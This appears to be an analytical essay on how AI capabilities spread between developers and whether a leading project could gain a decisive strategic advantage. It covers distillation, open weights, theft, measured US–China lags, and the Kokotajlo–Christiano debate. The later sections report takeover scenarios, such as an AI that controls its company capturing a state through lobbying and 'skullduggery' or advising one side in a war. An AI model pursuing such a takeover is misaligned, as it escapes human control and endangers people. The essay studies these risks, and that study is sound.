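Developers that buy from the same chipmakers and rent from the same cloud companies can get better hardware at about the same time, but they still have to know how to train a model with it.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that China's developers could not keep up without American hardware. US export controls prevent them from buying much of it freely, and many have rented it in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In late 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Reuters reported that Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by Huawei.

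A government can cut off supplies much faster than it can reverse the spread of an idea, so suppliers help followers only as long as the suppliers' governments allow it.

#### Independent rediscovery

A developer can learn a lot from the fact that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has succeeded, others know that the goal is possible and put more effort into reaching it. They have only the news of the success, and perhaps a few hints, so they still have to do the research. But they can skip many directions that the first laboratory had to try.

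In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1 didn't catch up completely. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute.

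Rediscovering the leaders' methods still takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI found that Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could simply copy the leaders' methods, they would need far fewer experiments.

#### Open-weight release

When a developer posts a model's weights online, anyone with enough hardware can run the model the same day. They can also modify it and use it to train other models, and the developer can't take the weights back. But they don't necessarily get the training data or the full method, so they may be unable to build the model's successor.

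In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said it would release the model's weights. At 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model up to then. That month, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, were all Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This ranking exaggerates their popularity, since most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter.

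Open-weight release spreads more ability between developers than any other channel, but it rarely spreads frontier abilities, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private. A startup with no model of its own can start from the best open model, several months behind the frontier, but has to close the remaining gap by other means. Open-weight release therefore increases the number of developers behind the leader without bringing them any closer to it. Companies also change their policies on open weights. In 2025 Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's example, while Meta, long the best-known American advocate of open weights, has moved towards closed releases.

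#### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can gain some of a stronger model's abilities by sending it a huge number of questions, collecting the answers and training its own model to give similar ones. This is usually called distillation, although specialists use the word more narrowly. The stronger model's weights and its developer's methods remain private.

Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can take a modest amount of data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model takes about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens.

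Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can bring a follower close to a leader's general abilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for a single narrow skill. Of the ways abilities spread, distillation most clearly favours followers, because the leader has no better model to learn from.

Distillation gave uneven results in DeepSeek's own experiments. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 79.8% on AIME, a harder mathematics contest. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH but only 28.9% on AIME. Larger distilled models did much better. Good reasoning generally also requires reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, so followers have to build the systems for that too.

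*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China. By the institute's estimate, this alone would imply a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes roughly half of that lead. The estimate is hard to check because published methods and rented chips would also shorten the lead.

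Leading developers can restrict this channel. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide the reasoning their models produce before answering. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is dealing with the consequences. A company can also refuse to sell access to its best model.

#### Theft

A thief can take ideas, data or weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China. The files could have helped someone build a better data centre, but they were far from enough to build a competitive model.

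Stolen weights would be worth much more, because the thief could run the model as soon as the copying finished. Weights are files and can spread quickly. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. LLaMA was not the best model of its time, and the leading companies guard their weights more closely. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model for many users, and would have trouble improving it without knowing how its developers had trained it.

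### How often the lead changes hands

If these channels work well, no model should stay far ahead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's count of the models that have held the top score on Epoch's index. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The lead changed 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was o1's, at just over three months.

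This appears to be a count of models, so it includes cases where a company replaced its own best model. Globaia, which runs a dashboard based on Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes between companies over a somewhat longer period. If the two counts use the same scores, at least five of the 17 changes were within a single company.

The size of the lead is more informative. Among the models in Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, the best from each of four American companies scored as follows:

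| Company | Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 |

The highest and lowest scores are 4.3 points apart, which is less than four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year reported by Epoch AI. Each score is uncertain by several points, so their order is uncertain too. These companies were near peers, at least in the models they had released.

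### How many months the followers trail

Most comparisons between leaders and followers use the calendar lag, and the details of the method make a surprisingly large difference.

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measured the lag from the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. To test significance, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

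*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on cyberattacks instead of general ability. AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, on the short tasks. On the network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

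The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured DeepSeek V4 on nine tests in five fields, including two that developers could not have trained on because the questions were not public. Shortly after Kimi K3 came out, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated a preliminary Epoch index score for it and compared it with earlier American models. It repeated the comparison on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more weight to coding and acting as an agent. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a figure for GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of the Epoch index.

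| Measured by | Follower | Tests | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, 2023–25 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the strict rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
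| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's general index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's internal tests had put the lag in cyber abilities at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its latest result suggests the gap has narrowed. But AISI warned that GLM-5.2 had matched models from before April 2026, when the leading models made a big jump in ability. It could not say whether open models would make the same jump as quickly. When AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together, it did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

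For China as a whole, 80,000 Hours puts the lag at about six and a half months, averaged over dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that the lag might grow to nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index at that time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Kimi K3 had placed third in July, but part of the apparent drop may be because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, and some of the new ones were harder for Chinese models.

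### What the measurements leave out

The capability gap is a separate measure from the lag in months. Epoch AI found that open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At 14 points a year, that gap is nearly seven months of progress, which is closer to the strict estimate of the lag than to the generous one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but by then the best closed model scored 60.

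Another measure of the gap is how long followers will need to reach the present frontier. The estimates by scaling01 use Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the frontier. It was released to selected users in April 2026 and scored about 161 on Epoch's index by scaling01's conversion. If Moonshot kept to its recent trend, it would reach that score in late December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's release but only a little over five months after Kimi K3's. Both figures are extrapolations from a few data points.

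Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state-run newspaper, but American sources publish similar numbers. Heffernan cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, based on ratings from Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers. The best American model scored 1,503 points there and the best Chinese one 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. The ratio of the two ratings is almost useless as a measure of ability, and none of these figures can be converted into a lead in months without knowing how fast the ratings rise.

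Followers may also have tuned their models to the tests. Epoch AI says this is a likely reason open models tend to do worse on private questions, and that its own estimate therefore probably understates the gap. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 of the 35 results Moonshot published, but those results included no demanding mathematics and nothing on cyberattacks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

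Distillation makes this problem worse, because a follower copies only what the leader's answers reveal. Epoch AI notes that distilled models may be weaker than their scores on well-known tests suggest, especially on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. Distillation could also help explain Kimi K3's trouble with exploits, since a model that refuses to write exploits produces few examples to copy. That explanation is speculative. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because CAISI based Kimi K3's cyber score on a single test of 41 tasks.

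None of these comparisons includes unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public announcement. American companies may also spend longer on safety tests before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true lag.

Still, the numbers reflect more than performance on tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. A model six months behind on the hardest problems may be good enough for ordinary ones.

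Measurements of general ability put the best Chinese and open-weight models between four and nine months behind the frontier, with the lower figures coming mostly from public tests and generous rules. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian is puzzled that people keep describing China as catching up when evaluations over the past year have consistently shown it months behind. The lag itself may explain this, because a follower that stays a constant number of months behind is always about to reach the level that impressed people half a year earlier.

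### Whether rising costs leave fewer near peers

Any number of developers can use the same idea at once, but a chip busy with one company's training run can't do another's. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in 2008 between a good design, which many can use, and computing power, which one AI might seize and defend. Ideas could therefore spread freely while fewer and fewer companies were able to use them at full scale.

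Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Zhipu's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI (2026), and had been doubling every year. A company can spend more than it earns if investors are willing, but if its budget doubles each year while a competitor's quadruples, the ratio between the two budgets grows eightfold in three years.

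There is the same imbalance in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's new data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

So far, though, compute has mattered less than these figures suggest. China's models are about half a year behind, even though China has a sixteenth of the computing power. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap has been fairly stable, and that this is why the gap in ability has been stable too. If so, we can't learn from the past few years what would happen if the compute gap grew quickly.

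The number of capable followers has also grown. CAISI observed in November 2025 that more Chinese companies were building models at the frontier of open-weight AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with dozens of strong Chinese developers. If one Chinese developer runs out of money or chips, another can take its place.

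This leaves two groups of developers. The first is a few American companies within a few months of each other, and a company must be able to spend tens of billions of dollars a year to belong to it. Meta rejoined this group in 2026, and Google has moved up and down within it. The second group is larger, mostly Chinese and about half a year behind, and its members get much of what they need from papers, open weights and the leaders' own outputs. Rising costs could shrink the first group. The second depends more on what it can get from others, and in late 2026 it was becoming harder to rent American chips and to distill the leaders' models.

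Premise 2 therefore holds reasonably well for released models, if "soon" means between a few weeks and nine months. Hanson was right that advances in AI leak, but developers' resources have also become more unequal, which is one of the conditions he said would make leads grow. Epoch AI adds that the gap in abilities could widen even if the compute gap stays the same, because the leaders can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research. It thinks this advantage was at most noticeable in early 2026, but expects it to become much larger within a few years.

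## How a lead grows or shrinks, and when it becomes decisive

The best followers are now four to nine months behind the frontier, which fits step 3, the claim that a leader's advantage stays at months. Premise 4 is that such a lead doesn't let one party overpower the rest. That is easy to believe when half a year of progress means a better coding assistant, but harder if AI makes all technology advance ten or a hundred times faster, because half a year might then bring progress that used to take decades.

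### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed Christiano's picture of the future, in which AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with steady growth and many competing projects. He still put at least a 30% chance on one project gaining the ability to take over the world, whether or not it used that ability. He worried mostly about an AI inside the leading project that didn't share its makers' aims.

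Kokotajlo drew his evidence from military history. He imagined giving countries Elo ratings, as in chess, and having countries from different years fight each other. A chess player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, by which he meant roughly that one new ship could sink all the old ones together. He concluded that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the industrial age, and that nobody did so because nobody got that far ahead.

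If technology advances ten times faster, 30 years of progress at the old pace takes three years. At a hundred times the old pace, it takes a little under four months. Kokotajlo thought technology projects quite often have leads of this size.

He also expected AI companies to keep secrets better than countries had. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs took it abroad anyway. A single company has far fewer ways to leak secrets than a whole economy. He didn't expect spying and leaking to speed up as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. And a project with rich backers could go for years without selling anything that rivals might copy.

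In his scenario the leading companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration. The first of them is a year ahead, and leaks cut this to six months, which is still plenty. At his own speed-ups, six months would be worth between 5 and 50 years of industrial-age progress. (He writes 15 to 150, which would require progress to be 30 to 300 times faster.)

One commenter objected to the comparison with 1939 Germany, pointing out that the world of 1910 didn't produce enough fuel and steel for a 1939 army, so the tanks would soon have stopped. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe first and rebuilt its industry there. Nobody can settle that, but the objection matters for AI because a company could be decades ahead in software and still depend on other companies' factories.

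### The flaw: leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found that his argument had mistakenly treated two different ways of measuring a lead as the same. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught this.

His argument used a simple model in which projects discover ideas and either share or hoard them. A project progresses faster when it can use more ideas. We can measure the leader's advantage by how many more ideas it has than the follower, or by how long the follower will take to get as many ideas as the leader has now.

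Suppose the leader has kept 300 ideas secret and projects gain 100 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If AI then raises the rate to 1,000 ideas a year for all projects, the leader still has its 300 extra ideas, but its lead shrinks to about four months, even though nothing has leaked.

| Speed of progress | Ideas gained per year | Time that 300 hoarded ideas are worth | Lead needed, in Kokotajlo's argument | The same lead in ideas |
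|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial age | 100 | 3 years | 30 years | 3,000 |
| 10 times faster | 1,000 | About 4 months | 3 years | 3,000 |
| 100 times faster | 10,000 | 11 days | About 4 months | 3,000 |

The last column shows that acceleration shortens the lead a project needs only when we measure the lead in time. The leader needs to be 3,000 ideas ahead at every speed, and it is 300 ahead. Kokotajlo overlooked this when he assumed that a project three years ahead before the acceleration could still be three years ahead afterwards. To keep that lead, the project would have to find another 2,700 ideas that nobody else has. He now thinks this is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

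He explained the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one starting three seconds after the other. If both speed up by three metres per second every second, they are 22.5 metres apart four seconds after the first car starts, and 76.5 metres apart after ten seconds, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Similarly, if no project shares anything, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its advantage in time stays the same.

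In practice, projects don't hoard everything. Kokotajlo considered a leader that makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. If progress is ten times faster than before, the leader with 300 hoarded ideas gains 900 public ideas in a year and finds 100 of its own, while the follower gains the same 900 and finds 90. The lead grows to 310 ideas, but because the follower now gains 990 ideas a year, it could close that gap in less than four months, compared with three years before the acceleration.

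Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a gradual takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common today. He gave up his claim that a leader would have a good chance of keeping such a lead. He also admitted that his new model did not fit well with his view of history, in which the balance of power has suddenly been upset many times.

### Selling, hoarding and reinvesting

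The model leaves out money. Christiano objected from the start that a project which refuses to sell its technology has less to spend on computing power and other people's inventions, so it falls behind projects that trade. Kokotajlo agreed that this is true in the long run, but said investors or a government could support a secretive project for a few years. But in an economy that doubles every year or two, backers who don't share in the growth soon become relatively poor. Kokotajlo thought this was a good point, and that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for its project.

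A company can also sell the use of its technology while keeping the method private, as Google does with its search engine and the leading AI companies do now. These AI companies earn the money that Christiano thought a company would lose by hoarding its technology, although rivals can still learn from the answers they sell by training their own models on them, which is called distillation.

The leader can then use its revenue to extend its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two rival economies that differ in their AI technology, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions fell into two groups: those where diffusion and the difficulty of rapid investment eroded the lead, and those where even a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance.

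In these simulations, a leader could become dominant with or without AI that improves AI. Developers learn how to improve AI as it is used more widely, and profits pay for more hardware. The follower did much better by acting while the gap was small. Acting late could still work against a lead built on sales and hardware, but it rarely worked against one built on AI improving itself.

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, works reliably and never escapes control, so these results describe an idealized economy. His "decisive economic advantage" is weaker than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", because a rival that can no longer catch up economically may still not have to obey the leader.

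### How fast a follower closes the gap

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines a follower's own research and its borrowing in one equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses it to study how long rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI. In words, it is:

follower's progress each month = its own research + a fixed fraction of the capability gap

In full:

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

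F is the leader's ability and F_B is the follower's. On this scale, an AI at 0 can automate machine-learning engineering and an AI at 1 surpasses human scientists in every field. The first term is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a_B and accelerates because research capacity grows at the rate γ and better AI makes research more productive (measured by φ). The second term is diffusion, in which the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap each month by learning from the leader.

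In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. With these inputs, δ is about 10.6% a month. The gap starts at 0.0585, so in the first month the follower gains about 0.0062 from diffusion and about 0.0014 from its own research. Diffusion therefore accounts for about 81% of the follower's initial progress.

A follower six months behind can need 12 months to catch a leader that is standing still, because diffusion fades as the gap closes. When the gap is half as wide, the follower learns half as much from the leader each month, and at the end it has to rely almost entirely on its own slow research. So catch-up time can be longer or shorter than the calendar lag.

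To see how much diffusion matters, suppose it stops altogether and the follower's own research stays the same. Gan assumes that research capacity doubles every 12 months. If the leader's capacity is 1 today, it was 0.707 six months ago, so it has risen by 0.293. When capacity grows exponentially, the total research done over a period is proportional to this rise. At the same level of AI ability, the follower starts with only 0.131 of the leader's capacity. To do as much research as the leader did in those six months, it has to raise its capacity by the same 0.293, to 0.424. That is 3.24 times its starting capacity, and with one doubling a year it takes about 20 months:

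12 × log₂(1 + 0.293/0.131) ≈ 20.3 months

The change in research productivity does not affect this calculation, because the follower passes through the same levels of AI ability as the leader did.

Cutting off diffusion is different from having a follower that never needed it. Gan also considers followers that are six months behind but do all their own research, and they catch up much sooner:

| A follower six months behind | Months to catch a halted leader |
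|---|---|
| Gan's main example, with 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12 |
| The same follower with the diffusion rate halved | 14.9 |
| The same follower with no diffusion | About 20 |
| A follower that was keeping pace by its own research alone | 6 |
| A follower with the leader's computing power and no diffusion | 4.4 |

All five followers have the same calendar lag, but their catch-up times range from about four months to 20 months. We therefore can't infer much from a measured lag about how long a leader could stop without being caught, unless we also know how much of its progress the follower makes on its own.

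Nobody has measured that share. The 81% follows from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes these numbers as illustrative. In a simpler version of the model, with steady research speeds and the same 12-month catch-up time, shortening the lag to four months raises the diffusion share to 94%, and lengthening it to eight months lowers the share to 58%.

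Gan's equation also assumes that the follower learns faster the further behind it is. Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that this holds at every distance. He compared a follower to a cyclist who loses the shelter of the leader's slipstream after dropping too far back. A developer far behind the frontier may lack the hardware or the understanding to use the leader's discoveries. Bostrom added that an AI that ran its own project would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe. In either case, the follower would get less from diffusion when Gan's equation gives it more.

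In Kokotajlo's corrected model, public ideas reach everyone at once, so a faster flow of them shrinks the lead as measured in time. In Gan's equation, the follower instead absorbs a fixed fraction of the gap each month. With steady speeds and the main example's inputs, the follower's lag settles at about eight months, and it is the same if leader and follower both do research ten times as fast.

The size of a lead therefore depends heavily on whether copying speeds up along with research. If AI systems can read a rival's paper and reproduce its results overnight, Kokotajlo's correction applies. If copying still depends on people changing jobs or on training runs that take three months, leads may last almost as long as they do now, with each month representing a larger gap in ability. Kokotajlo accepted a version of this point from a commenter. He said he was comfortable predicting, with an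 added "probably", that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in earlier accelerations.

### How far ahead is far enough?

In his 2018 essay, Christiano wrote that a 12-month lead might be decisive in a world already transformed by AI, but that getting one would be about as hard as building airplanes 30 years before anyone else. This implies that progress would be about 30 times faster than before, which is well within Kokotajlo's range, so the two roughly agreed on how much progress a year would bring. Christiano meant a year at that faster pace. Kokotajlo originally thought a year's lead would be easy to get because such leads are common now, but he largely conceded Christiano's point in his correction. If a leader is ahead by six months of progress at today's pace and the pace rises thirtyfold, its lead shrinks to about six days unless it keeps making discoveries that nobody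 else makes.

A small project also has to make up for its size. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would produce only about $10 trillion a year, a modest fraction of world output. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

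Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure at a rate of about $40 billion a year. A company spending that much would need to become 250 times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion. That jump is still enormous, but it is about 40 times smaller than it was in 2014, so Christiano's argument from size is weaker now.

Other members of the reading group doubted that a project needs to outproduce the world. One suggested that it could aim at a small part of the economy that matters most, such as armies, or steal what others make. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a successful company's assets than to let it rob everyone else. He allowed, however, that if the world suddenly discovered that AI research was worth far more than anyone had thought, a company with 0.01% of the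 world's resources could end up with 90%.

#### Companies and states

Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo about states, writing that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He added that this would tend to take less and less time as progress accelerated. A major power already has a large share of the world's resources, so it needs a much smaller technological advantage than a company does.

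This concession is important because the gradualist concludes that nobody will dominate the transition. Even with twenty competing companies, one country could still dominate it if most of the companies are there and its government can take control of them.

Kokotajlo's first reply on behalf of companies was that a company doesn't have to fight a state, because it can capture one through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, and perhaps "some skullduggery". He usually imagined that the company's AI had already taken control of the company. His favourite precedent was Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's wealth and population and ruled it three years later. Francisco Pizarro then did much the same in Peru.

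Participants in Grace's group pointed out that epidemics and many local allies helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

The conquests show that a small group can win without outproducing its opponents. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, since we remember Cortés because he succeeded. The Aztecs also knew almost nothing about Spain, whereas a government can tax, regulate, inspect and take over an AI company based in its country.

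His second reply was that research might be very unevenly distributed. If a single company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. The ideas model gives this some support. Suppose progress is 100 times faster than in the industrial age, and the leader gains 10,000 ideas a year, 7,000 of them public and 3,000 that it finds itself and keeps secret. Its nearest rival gains the same 7,000 public ideas and finds 1,000 of its own. The lead then grows by 2,000 ideas a year, so a leader that starts 300 ahead reaches the decisive 3,000 in about 16 months.

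If the leader finds only 1,000 ideas itself and the rival finds 900, the same growth takes 27 years. At ten times the industrial speed, even the leader with a 30% share needs more than 13 years. The calculation favours the leader by assuming that nobody rediscovers the ideas it hides. But it shows that the number of companies matters less than how much of the progress one company makes and keeps to itself.

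### Lags in past technology races

Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, and estimated how far the second country was behind the first:

| Technology | Approximate gap |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
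| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately targeted warheads | 60 months |

He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of important technology projects. Followers often had help from spies and published information. They also knew from the leader's success that the technology was possible, and fear of falling behind made them try harder. Lags were once much longer. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans took over a thousand years to learn to make porcelain.

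None of these six leads gave its holder control of the world, even though two lasted four years or more. This supports premise 4 for technology that progresses at twentieth-century speed. The Soviet Union held two of the leads, in satellites and human spaceflight, so being first in one technology didn't mean being first in the next.

The sample is small, and Bostrom chose technologies that two superpowers were racing to build. A follower with fewer resources might have taken much longer. All six technologies required a lot of new hardware. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be more like AI, because people often publish them and anyone can use them. AI is somewhere in between, since researchers can publish its methods but running them at full scale takes data centres.

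The comparison also depends on how long takeoff lasts. Even the one-month lag in human spaceflight is longer than Bostrom's entire fast takeoff, but in a takeoff lasting decades, a follower five years behind would still be able to compete.

### Being much stronger and still not winning

*Superintelligence 7* notes that AI could become far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because its many copies might work for different people. The owner of a new technology usually sells it widely, and the buyers use it for their own ends.

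Even a side with all the power may not get what it wants. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. The United States was far stronger than its opponents by every measure and still failed to achieve its political goals. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post had also raised Afghanistan, as a test of the claim that a 30-year lead is decisive. When the United States invaded in 2001, most of the serious weapons in the country came from a war that ended in 1989. Kokotajlo accepted the example but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

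Mateusz's most extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where tens to hundreds of people live with Stone Age technology. They have responded violently to most attempts at contact, and modern societies have not been able to impose their will on them by morally acceptable means.

The argument depends mostly on that last condition. India could occupy the island if it were willing to kill the people who live there, though Mateusz grants that outsiders have little to gain from contact anyway. He asks whether a country could use AI to make its values prevail without consequences it would find unacceptable, which is a much stricter test than Bostrom's. The examples are good evidence that a democracy with a large lead might not get its way. They are less reassuring about a ruler or an AI that doesn't care about the consequences, and Mateusz says that an AI might take over or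 badly destabilize civilization even if no country could use it to dominate the others.

He also describes leads that are valuable but not decisive. A country might be sure of winning a war against its rivals but only with heavy losses, or it might get better terms in negotiations but still have to compromise. The gradualist argument is compatible with such leads, because premise 4 rules out only domination.

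### Would the others combine?

Gradualists often expect weaker parties to join forces against a leader that gets too far ahead. Christiano thought such a coalition would look much like the world economy, in which everyone trades with everyone else. A leader that refused to trade would compete against the combined research of all the others.

Kokotajlo doubted that this would work. He thought the leader could take ideas from a large, open coalition more easily than the coalition could take them from the leader, because someone in a large group always talks. To stop the leaks, the coalition would have to put a few people in charge of everything, which would make it another secretive project. He pointed out that the second to tenth most powerful countries could always unite against the most powerful one, but usually don't. Part of his case was that AI progress comes mainly from a few gifted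 people talking face to face. Christiano thought it came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software. The vast sums that AI companies now spend on chips suggest that Christiano was closer to the truth, and a coalition of rich countries can pool computing power.

Kokotajlo himself predicted that projects would merge into two or three blocs of almost equal strength. That would leave far fewer competitors, but none would have a decisive advantage.

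Rivals can also respond by attacking. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essays, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. He concludes that the United States and its allies must build it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise for the sake of argument and draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if the first country to build such an AI can dominate the rest, rivals that know this and want to survive have a strong reason to stop it beforehand, by war if necessary.

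Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it is confident that the other will too. On their account, a country only months behind may be most dangerous just before the leader's advantage becomes decisive, because that is its last chance to act.

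## When companies keep models and methods to themselves

Rivals can respond to a lead only if they can see it, and the measured lags cover only released models. If the leader holds its models back for longer than its followers do, it is further ahead than those figures suggest:

true lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Suppose the followers' released models are six months behind the leader's. If the leader keeps each model for four months before releasing it and the followers keep theirs for one, the followers' newest unreleased models are nine months behind the leader's.

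### Four things a company can hide

A company can hide a method, a finished model, how heavily it uses that model in its own research, or the entire project. Each kind of secrecy blocks different channels of diffusion.

| What the company hides | What this closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A method | Publication | Staff moves, theft, rediscovery, and training on the model's outputs if the company sells access |
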